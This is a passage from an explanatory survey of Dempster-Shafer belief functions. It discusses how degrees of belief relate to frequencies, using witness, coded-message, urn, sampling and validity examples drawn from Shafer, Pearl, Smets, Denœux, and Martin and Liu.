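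Hardly anyone would doubt two agreeing witnesses that much. The figure is so low because the ratio assumes every unreliable witness would report a fallen tree whether or not there was one. A better estimate would require the rate at which unreliable witnesses invent fallen trees, but nobody has counted this, and Shafer wants to avoid making up such numbers.

### Randomly coded messages

A witness who is either reliable or not can support only one proposition. For evidence that could mean several things, Shafer uses a coded message. Betty knows the true answer to a question and chooses a set of answers that contains it. Sally picks a code at random, with known probabilities and independently of Betty's choice, and sends the set in that code. The recipient knows the codes and their probabilities but not which code Sally picked, so he decodes the message with each code. His belief in A is the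 total probability of the codes that decode the message to a set implying A.

Suppose Sally picks a code at random to encode a message about a ball. The message decodes to {a} under a code she picks with probability 0.5, to {a, b} under one with probability 0.3, and to the whole frame under one with probability 0.2. The belief in {a} is 0.5, and the belief in {a, b} is 0.8. In 1,000 messages, Sally would use the first code about 500 times, but the other 999 messages may concern different questions.

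If one of the codes turns the message into the empty set, Sally can't have used that code, so the recipient drops it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is fair only if Betty chooses her set without knowing Sally's codes. If she knew which code Sally would use, she might be able to pick a set whose coded form would decode to falsehoods under most of the other codes.

Two messages in independently chosen codes can be treated as one message in a pair of codes, and decoding it with every possible pair gives Dempster's rule. The analogy applies to evidence that works like a coded message, such as an apparent erasure in a document, which may mean any of several things. The code probabilities then represent how often each interpretation was right for similar evidence in the past.

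### A link that holds only once

Shafer calls the link between codes and answers a compatibility relation. For the tree, the relation is "if Betty is reliable, the tree fell", and it exists only once she speaks. Another witness from her class might report a missing dog, and that witness's reliability would imply that the dog is missing. Shafer calls such a relation transitory because it holds for the case at hand but not for every case in the reference class that supplies the 80%.

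In the urn, the link between an accurate label and the truth holds for every ball. Because of this link, which Shafer calls a permanent relation, the share of {a} labels is a lower bound on the share of a balls. The 80% share of reliable witnesses gives no lower bound on the share of cars hit by trees, since nearly all of these witnesses are talking about something else.

One could invent the missing population by imagining many occasions on which a witness like Betty reports a tree on the car and assuming that the report is true on at least 80% of them. Shafer replies that this story has nothing to do with his evidence. He accepts that some belief functions rest on permanent relations, but he thinks transitory relations account for the most useful applications. Lemmer's sensor example involves permanent relations, and Shafer would not combine the sensors' reports by Dempster's rule either.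 He and Lemmer disagree about how common such cases are among the theory's applications.

### The probability that the evidence proves A

Pearl restates belief in A as the ordinary probability that A can be proved. If the evidence leaves several sets of axioms open, each with a known probability, the belief in A is the total probability of the sets from which A follows. Dempster's rule combines the axioms from two sources and conditions on their not contradicting each other.

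Shafer is uncomfortable with the phrase "probability of provability" because it suggests a permanent relation. He argues that listening to witnesses like Betty throughout his life would not prove, 90% of the time, that a tree fell on his car, because they presumably would not always tell him that.

Pearl's own objection is that people who make decisions need the probability that A is true. Engineers diagnosing a circuit, for example, want to know how likely a component is to be faulty. The belief in a fault instead measures how likely it is that a fault in that component is the only possible explanation. Pearl warns that relying on this measure could lead to bad decisions about testing and replacement.

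Suppose that a test on 100 broken circuit boards, each with one faulty part, proves that part X is faulty on 20 and part Y on 30. The test can't distinguish between X and Y on the other 50, but X is the faulty part on 45 of them. The belief is 0.2 for X and 0.3 for Y, while the true shares of faulty parts are 0.65 and 0.35. A shop that can stock only one kind of spare and picks the part with the higher belief will stock Y and repair 35 boards instead of 65. It would also choose Y if it used the plausibilities, which are 0.7 for X and 0.8 for Y.

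Pearl looked for tasks that call for a belief value. A builder might ask how likely it is that shortages will force a change of design, rather than how likely the change is for any reason. But other shortages can make the whole schedule impossible, and the builder can't rule this out in advance, so the rescaling in Dempster's rule is not justified. In diagnosis, the rescaling is justified because something did cause the fault and the evidence must therefore be consistent, but Pearl found little reason to ask about necessity. The only case he found that justifies both the rescaling and the question about necessity is one in which someone asks, years after the project is finished, how likely it is that a certain decision had been unavoidable.

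Shafer answers that people turn to belief functions because sometimes no convincing probability of truth exists. This answer works for Betty's tree but not for the circuit boards, since the shop can open them and count.

A criminal trial lies between these cases. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* gives an example in which one of two suspects committed a crime, and the culprit is known to have a DNA characteristic found in 10% of the population. The first suspect has it, and nobody knows whether the second does. Kerkvliet and Meester see no reason to assign either suspect a prior probability of guilt. They assign a belief of 0.9 to the first suspect's guilt, which is the probability that the second lacks the characteristic. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities gets 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

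These figures are close, but both could be far from the frequency of guilt. Suppose that in 10,000 such cases the first suspect is guilty only 1,000 times. About 100 of these guilty suspects have the characteristic. In about 90 of the other 9,000 cases, the innocent suspect and the culprit both have it. So only 100 of the 190 matching suspects, or 53%, are guilty. A court that convicted every suspect whose guilt had a belief of 0.9 would be wrong almost half the time. Kerkvliet and Meester refuse to assume a prior because courts don't know such shares, but the share could still be this low.

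### Two code books with the same belief

Laskey examines what the canonical examples leave out. In the spy example, BANANA means "no attack" only in the more probable code, so the belief that there will be no attack is 2/3. Laskey changes the less probable code so that it has one word for an attack and uses BANANA for everything else. BANANA in that code still doesn't prove anything, so the belief remains 2/3.

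The frequencies do change. Suppose that the spy learns on 150 missions that there will be no attack and on another 150 learns nothing:

| Codes | BANANA after learning of no attack | BANANA after learning nothing | Share that means "no attack" | Belief in no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| changed | 150 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Whatever the spy's record, BANANA doubles the odds that she learned of no attack if the original codes were used, and triples them if the changed codes were used. The match in the first row depends on the spy being equally likely to learn of an attack or of no attack. Laskey cites a result by P. M. Williams that, when each code word has a single meaning, the masses equal the Bayesian probabilities of the possible original messages, provided these messages were all equally probable beforehand.

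Someone who follows Shafer's reasoning will accept that the two beliefs are equal, because in both versions a code with probability 2/3 proves that there will be no attack and the other code proves nothing. A Bayesian will object that the changed code also fits a spy who learned of no attack, so the message should count for more. Laskey thinks the choice between these views is central to the dispute. It depends on whether a person who leaves part of a probability model unspecified should still respect what every completed version of the model would imply.

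### Belief without any probability

Smets went further than Shafer and removed every connection with probability. In his transferable belief model, the masses are parts of someone's belief. When some answers turn out to be impossible, the mass moves to those that remain, which is how the model got its name.

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, imagines a witness who testifies that a murderer is male, and assigns the testimony a reliability of 0.7. A Bayesian who considers both sexes equally likely beforehand adds half of the remaining 0.3 and gets 0.85. Smets keeps the belief that the murderer is male at 0.7, because nobody picked the murderer at random from a population that was half male. If the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, and Phil turns out to be innocent, the 0.7 belief moves to Tom.

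The model doesn't rescale when Betty and Sally contradict each other. The 0.48 stays on the empty set as a measure of their conflict, and the beliefs are 0.32 that the tree fell and 0.12 that it didn't. For decisions, Smets uses a separate level he calls pignistic, from the Latin word for a bet, where he divides each mass equally among the members of its set and rescales. This gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.

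These happen to be the right frequencies if unreliable witnesses answer by tossing a coin. Of the 26 contradictory pairs, Betty is right in the 16 where only she is reliable and in about 2 of the 4 where neither witness is, and 18/26 is 0.69. If unreliable witnesses answered some other way, the frequency would differ, and someone who bet at these odds would gain or lose money. Smets says that nobody could assess a model of belief that didn't lead to observable decisions, but people's decisions show what they believe, not how often they are right.

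Smets's example of three soldiers who guard a camp shows that a degree of belief can exceed the frequency with which the proposition is true. If an attacker sees that post 2 is empty, Smets's belief that the guard is at post 1 rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the probability that the officer picked the first or the third soldier. Suppose the first soldier always goes to post 2 and the second to post 3. Over 300 nights, post 2 is empty on 200, and the guard is at post 1 on only 100 of these. Smets knows that a probabilist will want to revise the soldiers' probabilities when post 2 is empty. He answers that the model contains no probabilities for where the soldiers go, and that anyone who insists on them should use upper and lower probabilities instead.

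Shafer accepts that the mathematics can stand on its own, but says that anyone who wants to use it needs standard cases to measure evidence against. He points out that Smets sets degrees of belief equal to frequencies when the frequencies are known, which provides such a standard.

Dempster also came to reject the idea that lower and upper probabilities enclose an unknown true value. In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* (2007), he regrets that his original terms invite this reading, since "true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory". He gives each statement three probabilities that add up to 1: one for it, one against it and one for "don't know". For example, if an unreliable counter shows 5, one might put mass 0.5 on {5}, 0.25 on {4, 5} and 0.25 on {5, 6}. The three probabilities are then 0.5, 0 and 0.5 for "the true count is 5", and 0, 0.75 and 0.25 for "the true count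 is 4".

This settles what Dempster meant, but the shares of a, b and c in an urn exist whether or not the theory includes them, and the proof for a single accurate sensor still holds. Dempster also says that every statement in a model is in fact either true or false, so someone could collect many statements with 0.8 "for" them and count how many were true.

### The demand for a check

Lemmer and Kłopotek both wanted numbers that people could check against data. Kłopotek and Matuszewski also consider whether the theory might instead describe how people reason. One could test this by giving the opinions of two independent experts to 1,000 people who have never heard of the theory and seeing whether their conclusions match Dempster's rule. They knew of no such experiment, and they write that without one, a computer that reasons with the theory would "tell us what we have to think and not what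 we think".

They also object to probabilities of provability. Checking these probabilities means keeping records of the experts' mistakes, which produces a model of the experts and not of the world. It's unclear how to score the records, too, because a false specific statement and a false general one may not deserve the same weight. The same difficulty arises for Shafer's witnesses. A class of witnesses who make only vague claims will have a better record than a class who make specific ones, so a reliability of 80% means little unless the new report is about as specific as the old ones.

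Kłopotek and Matuszewski quote a more theoretical complaint from Wasserman, who compared belief functions with Bruno de Finetti's Bayesian theory. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. He then asked what such a person would have to believe about frequencies.

His answer uses exchangeability. Someone's beliefs about a series of draws from an urn, with each ball put back, are exchangeable if the order of the results doesn't affect how probable they consider the series. For instance, they consider any series of ten draws with three a balls as probable as any other with three. De Finetti proved that a person with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series must reason as if every draw had the same unknown chance of being an a, and must be certain that the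 share of a balls will settle at that chance. If this person starts by considering every share equally likely and then sees 30 a balls in 100 draws, their probability that the next ball is an a is 31/102, or about 0.30.

Wasserman wrote that Bayesian theory "contains within it a definition of frequency probability", along with the assumptions needed to use it. He argued that belief functions had nothing comparable because Shafer kept beliefs and frequencies separate, so nobody had defined a belief function that is a frequency.

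Shafer denied that he wanted to separate belief from frequency. In a fair game of chance, he replied, a long-run frequency is also a reasonable degree of belief, and every use of probability draws on that case. He thought de Finetti's theory was a mistake. He saw no reason to demand a single price, because a person may reasonably want a gap between buying and selling prices, or refuse to bet against someone better informed. In a game of chance, the single price is fair because buyers and sellers break even in the long run. Shafer argued that frequencies justify adding the price of a ticket on *a* to the price of a ticket on *b*, so de Finetti can't start from additive beliefs and derive frequencies from them.

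That is an argument against de Finetti, and it does not fill Wasserman's gap. Shafer said he shared Wasserman's curiosity about extending de Finetti's mathematics to belief functions but had not followed up his own 1982 work on it. He most wanted a theorem showing that, as evidence accumulates on more and more related questions and nothing biases the choice of propositions, the degrees of belief are related to how often the propositions are true. He had no proof, but the theorem would supply a frequency of truth after all, counted across many different questions.

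### Beating the beliefs

Betting offers a way to state such a connection. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) defines a degree of belief as the highest price at which a person would buy a ticket, without having to sell at that price. For the jammed scale, this person would pay up to 0.2 for a ticket on a. They would also pay up to 0.5 for a ticket on "not a", which amounts to selling a ticket on a for 0.5. As in de Finetti's theory, conditions on the prices then characterise belief functions. But prices can satisfy these conditions and still be far too high. Someone willing to pay 0.9 for a ticket on a and 0.1 for a ticket on "not a" satisfies them, but will lose money by repeatedly buying tickets on a at that price if a comes up one time in five.

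Shafer's later proposal concerns whether the bets succeed. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* builds on an idea of the mathematician Jean Ville. A forecaster announces a price for each event in a series, and a skeptic buys or sells tickets at that price, never risking more than the starting capital. If the prices are good, the skeptic will not multiply that capital by a large factor. When the prices come from a correct probability distribution, the chance that a given strategy multiplies its capital by 20 is at most 1/20. The events don't have to be repetitions of one another, so the method suits transitory relations.

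With belief functions the test runs in one direction. The believer buys at the price Bel(A), so the skeptic is someone who sells to the believer at that price. (Shafer's text describes a strategy that buys tickets for Bel(A), but the argument supports only selling. A vacuous belief function gives a doubtful proposition belief 0, and anyone who could get tickets on it for nothing would profit whenever it was true.)

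Suppose 100 witnesses from Betty's class testify about 100 different matters, and only 70 of their reports are true. On each report, a skeptic sells 0.625 tickets per unit of capital, at 0.8 per ticket. Each false report multiplies the skeptic's capital by 1.5, and each true one by 0.875. The capital grows about 17-fold after 100 reports, and about 280-fold after 200 if the same proportion are true. The claim that 80% of these witnesses are reliable is hard to maintain after such gains. If 80 of the 100 reports are true, the skeptic loses more than 90% of the capital.

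This gives Lemmer and Kłopotek a number that data can refute. The reports have only the kind of witness in common, yet a belief of 0.8 in each implies that roughly 80% or more of them are true in the long run.

The interpretation also requires a judgement that nobody can use the message's content to beat the probabilities of the codes. Shafer presents this as a judgement about relevance, but records can show that it is wrong. In the version of the example where the spy seldom learns anything, BANANA means "no attack" only one time in six. If the enemy attacks on the other mornings, a skeptic who sells a ticket on "no attack" for 2/3 whenever BANANA arrives will win five times out of six, without having to know why. If witnesses always lie when they are unreliable, a skeptic can win by selling tickets on their reports at 0.92 only when Betty and Sally agree, since those reports are true 86%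 of the time.

Such a test requires someone to find out the truth eventually. Kerkvliet and Meester admit that independent repetitions make little sense in many legal cases, though they find it reassuring that beliefs would be lower limits on frequencies if cases could be repeated. But we can't use an imaginary series of cases to find out that a belief is too high. If courts never learn which of the 190 matching suspects were innocent, the skeptic can't collect on any ticket, and nobody will discover that the belief of 0.9 is too high, although only 53% of the suspects are guilty.

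## Belief functions estimated from samples

A betting test can expose bad beliefs once enough outcomes are known, but people usually need a belief function before then and have to build it from limited data. In the urn example, the masses that bounded the shares came from a count of all 100 balls. Suppose instead that the urn holds too many balls to count, so someone draws them one at a time, notes each ball's true label and puts it back.

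### Why a sample gives no certain bounds

Drawing a b ball from an urn shows that the share of b balls is above 0. But if we don't know how many balls the urn holds, that share could still be arbitrarily small. Denœux (2006), in *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions*, points out that a belief function that is certain to stay below the true shares would have to be vacuous, however large the sample.

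Statisticians deal with this by giving up certainty. A 95% confidence interval comes from a rule that produces an interval containing the true share in 95% of samples, whatever that share is. The interval from any one sample either contains the true share or doesn't, and nobody can tell which from the sample alone.

Shafer questions the idea that belief functions are bounds on frequencies, because it supposes that someone knows a family of distributions containing the true one. Sampling is the obvious way to learn about a frequency, but in Shafer's view a sample doesn't identify a family that is sure to contain the true distribution. A statistician can get an estimate, a confidence interval, a test result or a posterior distribution from the sample. A family could represent vague guesses, but Shafer notes that making the guesses precise may be easier.

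Dubois and Prade argued that observations that are sets, like the jammed scale's labels, do lead to a family. Shafer replied that statisticians would ask whether the model includes rules for how wide each set is. If it does, he saw the data as an ordinary statistical problem. His objection applies to a sample of the labels, which only estimates their shares, but not to an urn whose accurate labels someone has counted in full, since those counts determine a family.

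### Predicting the next ball

Denœux's method uses n draws to construct a belief function for the label of the next ball. It must meet two requirements:

- As n grows, the belief in every set of labels converges to the set's true share.
- In at least a stated proportion of samples, such as 99%, the beliefs in all sets are at or below the true shares at the same time.

The method starts with confidence intervals for all the labels, wide enough to be correct simultaneously. Denœux uses intervals published by the statistician Leo Goodman. For a label drawn N times, the limits are

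[b + 2N ± √(b(b + 4N(n − N)/n))] / [2(n + b)]

where b depends on the confidence level and the number of labels. For three labels at the 99% level, b is about 8.615.

In Denœux's example, 100 draws from an urn with three colours give counts of 20, 30 and 50. Suppose these are the counts of a, b and c in draws from the urn with true shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Roughly one sample in 20 would be at least this unrepresentative. The intervals are 0.109 to 0.339 for a, 0.186 to 0.446 for b and 0.359 to 0.641 for c.

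The lower limits become the masses on {a}, {b} and {c}. The share of {a, b} must be at least 1 − 0.641 = 0.359, because c has at most 0.641. The masses on {a} and {b} total 0.294, so {a, b} gets the other 0.065. In the same way, {a, c} gets 0.086 and {b, c} gets 0.116. The remaining 0.079 goes to the whole frame.

| Set | Share of the sample | Belief | True share | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
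| {a} | 0.2 | 0.109 | 0.3 | 0.339 |
| {b} | 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.3 | 0.446 |
| {c} | 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.4 | 0.641 |
| {a, b} | 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.6 | 0.641 |
| {a, c} | 0.7 | 0.554 | 0.7 | 0.814 |
| {b, c} | 0.8 | 0.661 | 0.7 | 0.891 |

All the limits hold here. If 3,000 of 10,000 draws were a balls, the interval for a would shrink to [0.287, 0.314].

Labels can be imprecise as well as sampled. Suppose the 100 draws are readings from the jammed scale, with the same counts of 20 labels of {a}, 50 of {b, c} and 30 missing readings. With 99% confidence, at least 0.109 of the urn's balls have the label {a} and at least 0.359 have the label {b, c}. Since the scale is accurate, the share of a is then between 0.109 and 0.641. A full count gave 0.2 to 0.5, so sampling widened the interval at both ends.

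### Intervals that no belief function fits

The lowest shares that the intervals allow always form a belief function when there are two or three labels, but may not when there are four or more. Denœux gives the example of 220 psychiatric patients, of whom 91 were neurotic, 49 depressed and 37 schizophrenic, and 43 had a personality disorder. At the 95% level, the lower limits for the four diagnoses are 0.334, 0.161, 0.115 and 0.137, which add up to 0.747. The sets of two get no mass, and the four sets of three get 0.451 in total. These masses add up to about 1.2, so the whole frame would need a mass of about −0.2, but masses cannot be negative.

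Denœux solves this with a linear programme, which finds the masses that make the sum of the beliefs in all sets as large as possible without letting any belief exceed its lower limit. Since this can only lower the beliefs, the confidence guarantee still holds. For the patients, one optimal solution keeps the four masses on single diagnoses and divides the remaining 0.253 among the sets of three.

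A simpler option is to put all of the 0.253 on the whole frame, which also meets both requirements but gives looser limits. For example, the upper limit for neurosis rises from 0.498 to 0.587.

The number of sets doubles with each additional label, so the linear programme is practical only up to about 10 to 15 labels. If the labels have a natural order, Denœux puts mass only on runs of neighbouring labels, for which there is a direct formula. Applied to records of January rainfall in Arizona from 1895 to 2004, this method gives a belief of 0.055 and a plausibility of 0.317 that next January's rainfall will exceed 2.25 inches. Reading these as limits on a frequency assumes that each January's rainfall is an independent draw from the same distribution.

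### Smets's chance process

Denœux based his requirements partly on the philosopher Ian Hacking's principle that someone who knows the frequency of an event should have a degree of belief in it equal to that frequency. Smets (2013) used this principle in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* to work out what to believe when the frequencies are only partly known.

For two outcomes, success and failure, his answer amounts to drawing a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and counting a success if the threshold is no higher than the probability of success. If that probability is known to be 0.3, the belief in success is 0.3. If it is only known to lie between 0.3 and 0.4, success is certain for thresholds below 0.3 and failure is certain for those above 0.4. The belief in success is then 0.3 and the plausibility 0.4, which are the limits on the frequency.

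With three outcomes, the results can differ from those limits. Smets asks about an urn of 100 balls, with 30 to 40 black, 10 to 50 white and the rest red. If a, b and c are the lowest possible shares of the three colours and A, B and C the highest, his formula for the first colour is

Bel = a / (a + B + C)

The belief in black is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.21, although at least 30 balls are certainly black. The plausibility is 0.56, although at most 40 are. On a frame with only "black" and "not black", the same knowledge gives a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.4. Smets accepts the difference because his theory doesn't require belief to equal the lowest possible frequency. The wider limits of 0.21 and 0.56 still contain the true share of black balls, but they are less informative than the facts allow.

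His method has the opposite problem when the only information is a sample. After r successes and s failures, it gives

Bel(success) = r / (r + s + 1) and Bel(failure) = s / (r + s + 1)

The remaining 1 / (r + s + 1) is uncommitted. Dempster derived the same formula in the 1960s. According to *Statistical inference with belief functions*, Shafer's 1982 construction for an infinite sequence of trials also leads to Dempster's solution when there are two outcomes.

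Dempster's beliefs meet Denœux's first requirement because they converge to the true frequencies, but they fail the second badly. Denœux simulated 100 samples of 30 draws from an urn in which 30% of the balls were white. About 95% of his own belief functions, built at the 95% level, stayed at or below the true shares, while most of Dempster's did not. Dempster's limits are correct only if the sample contains exactly 9 white balls, which happens about 16% of the time. With 100 draws, the sample must contain exactly 30 white balls, which happens about 9% of the time.

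More data makes this worse because Dempster's uncommitted mass shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the typical sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Denœux's uncommitted mass also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Reading Dempster's or Smets's figures as limits on a share is therefore usually wrong, though only slightly if the sample is large.

### Validity

Denœux's method concerns the next draw, which people will eventually see. Often the question is about a fixed quantity that nobody will ever observe directly, such as a ball's exact weight. Martin and Liu (2012), in *Inferential models*, proposed a requirement for this case, called validity. A method is valid if, for every false statement A about the quantity and every α between 0 and 1,

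P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α

The probability is taken over repeated samples. For example, a false statement may get a belief of 0.95 or more in at most 5% of samples. Equivalently, a true statement may get a plausibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of samples.

Suppose a ball weighs exactly 4 grams, and a scale's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 gram. Dempster's method subtracts a random error from the reading, so its beliefs about the weight form a normal distribution centred on the reading. Whatever the reading, this distribution assigns a probability of at most 0.08 to weights between 3.9 and 4.1 grams. The false statement that the weight lies outside this range therefore gets a belief of at least 0.92.

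Martin and Liu replace the random error with a random set of errors. Their method has three steps:

1. Write the unknown weight as the reading minus an unknown error.
2. Draw a random error and take the set of all errors smaller than it in size.
3. Subtract every error in this set from the reading, which gives an interval of possible weights. The belief in a statement is the probability that it holds throughout the interval.

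For a reading of 5 grams, the belief that the weight is not between 3.9 and 4.1 grams drops from 0.95 to 0.63. This belief reaches 0.92 for only about 6% of readings. Martin and Liu prove that the method is valid whenever the random set has a corresponding property for predicting the error and the third step never produces an empty set.

The caution also lowers belief in the true statement that the ball weighs more than 3.5 grams, from 0.93 to 0.87. Martin and Liu recommend choosing the random set to suit the statement. For a statement with a single cut-off, a suitable set can recover all of the lost belief.

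Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, uses a theorem by Balch and colleagues to argue that no ordinary probability distribution can be valid in such problems. For any rule that turns data into a probability distribution with a density, some false statements receive high probability in almost every sample. In the example, narrowing the range to 3.99–4.01 grams raises the minimum belief in the false statement that the weight lies outside it from 0.92 to 0.992. Such statements rule out only a small range of weights, but Martin argues that the size of the range shouldn't affect how reliable the method is, because a small range can contain the truth.

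A method can leave a gap between belief and plausibility and still be invalid. Martin and Liu give an example in which someone counts events to estimate their average number per hour. If the true average is 5, Dempster's method gives that value a plausibility of at most 0.176, whatever the count. A rule that rejects every value with a plausibility below 0.2 would therefore always reject the true average.

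*Statistical inference with belief functions* criticises the random sets for having no link to anything observable. This is a fair criticism of how a particular belief is interpreted, since two analysts can choose different valid sets and report different numbers for the same reading, but the guarantee still holds for both of them.

### A property of the method

Validity describes how a method performs over many samples. Martin explains that it has to, because when nobody will ever learn the true value, one can only ask whether the method would often mislead people who used it repeatedly. A forecast about something observable, like the next ball, can be compared with what happens.

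The belief of 0.359 in c from the sample of 100 draws is a proposed lower limit on the share of c balls. The 99% is roughly the proportion of samples in which all such limits are correct. Neither number is the probability that this particular limit is correct.

Validity does not guarantee a good record among the statements that someone ends up believing. Suppose someone uses a valid method to test 1,000 statements, of which 990 are false. Up to about 50 of the false statements could get a belief of 0.95 or more. Even if all 10 true statements did too, only 10 of the 60 strongly supported statements would be true. A skeptic who sold tickets on those 60 for 0.95 each would make a large profit.

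Other methods offer similar guarantees. In a confidence structure, for example, the probabilities underlying the random sets are no higher than the rates at which the corresponding confidence sets contain the true value. *Frequency-calibrated belief functions* (Denoeux and Li, 2018) reviews the field.

### Dempster's rule after sampling

Denœux wanted a belief function rather than a set of intervals so that people could combine it with other evidence. But his guarantee doesn't extend to the combined function if the other evidence is another sample from the same urn. Suppose an urn is 30% a, 30% b and 40% c, and three people each draw 100 balls and get exactly those proportions. At the 99% level, each person's limits for the share of c are 0.270 and 0.546. Combining the three belief functions by Dempster's rule gives limits of 0.468 and 0.501, which exclude the true share of 0.4. The combined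 limits for a are 0.244 and 0.273, which exclude its true share of 0.3. Treating the draws as one sample of 300 gives limits of 0.321 and 0.485 for c, which are narrower than each person's and still contain the true share.

Smets warns against a similar mistake. If one source shows that the true distribution is in one family and another shows that it is in a second family, the belief function should be built from the overlap of the two families. Applying Dempster's rule to the two separate belief functions generally gives a different answer, which Smets considers wrong because the same underlying distribution links the two sources.

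The rule offers no guarantee for inferential models either. According to course slides from NC State University, Dempster's own model isn't valid, and he wasn't aiming for validity. Martin and Syring (2019), in *Validity-Preservation Properties of Rules for Combining Inferential Models*, compared common ways of combining valid models and concluded that the best available strategy was to reduce the data to fewer dimensions before building a model. For two weighings of the same ball, this could mean averaging the readings and building one model from the average.

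Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, considers how to combine models when only the finished models are available. A standard approach multiplies their plausibilities for each value and rescales the results so that the highest is 1. This can destroy validity. Suppose two analysts unknowingly build identical models from the same data. The product is then the square of the original plausibility, and rescaling changes nothing because the highest value is already 1. If the original plausibility of the true value is 0.05 or less in 5% of samples, its square is 0.05 or less in about 22%.

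Dempster's rule also multiplies the plausibilities of single values. Its rescaling never raises the products more than Cella's does, so Dempster's rule fails wherever this product rule fails.

Before rescaling, Cella's remedy replaces each combined score with the probability of getting a score that low or lower if the value is true. For two independent models, this changes a product t to t(1 − ln t), so plausibilities of 0.2 and 0.25, whose product is 0.05, give 0.20. If nobody knows how the models depend on each other, doubling their average plausibility, up to a maximum of 1, is safe.

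### Frequencies that never settle

All these methods assume the urn has fixed shares, so the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows. An interval can also describe relative frequencies that never converge. Suppose a machine produces 1 light ball, then 10 heavy ones, 100 light ones, 1,000 heavy ones and so on. The share of light balls is about 0.091 after 1,111 balls and 0.909 after 11,111, and it will keep swinging between values close to 1/11 and 10/11. Even someone who knew the whole sequence would have no single long-run share to report, so neither more labels nor a larger sample would remove the interval.

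In 1982, Walley and Terrence Fine developed a theory of repeated trials in which the chances themselves are lower and upper probabilities. *Statistical inference with belief functions* describes their method for estimating the lower probability of an event A from n observations:

estimate = the smallest of r_j(A) for j from k(n) to n

Here r_j(A) is the relative frequency of A after j observations, and k(n) is a starting point that increases without limit as n grows. For the machine, let k(n) be the square root of n. After 11,111 balls, the share of light balls is 0.909, but the estimate is 0.091, the lowest share since about the 105th ball. Walley and Fine proved a counterpart of the law of large numbers, in which confidence that the estimate is close to the lower probability increases with the number of observations.

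The survey notes that Lemmer took the opposite view, but the two positions are compatible. Lemmer's counterexample concerns combining belief functions by Dempster's rule, and the estimator does not combine belief functions.

Christian Fröhlich, Rabanus Derr and Robert Williamson have since based a theory of imprecise probability on sequences whose relative frequencies diverge. Their upper and lower probabilities are the highest and lowest values that the frequencies keep returning to. A finite record can't prove that frequencies will never settle, since it could be the start of a sequence whose frequencies settle later.

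With two outcomes, such limits always form a belief function. The machine's limits would put a mass of 1/11 on light, 1/11 on heavy and 9/11 on the frame. With three or more outcomes, they may not form one. Suppose someone cycles through three urns, drawing from each until the overall shares of the labels are close to that urn's. One urn holds equal numbers of balls labelled a and b, another a and c, and the third b and c. The share of each label then keeps swinging between 0 and 0.5. Pearl's case of three events with probability at most 1/2 each has the same limits, and no belief function fits them.
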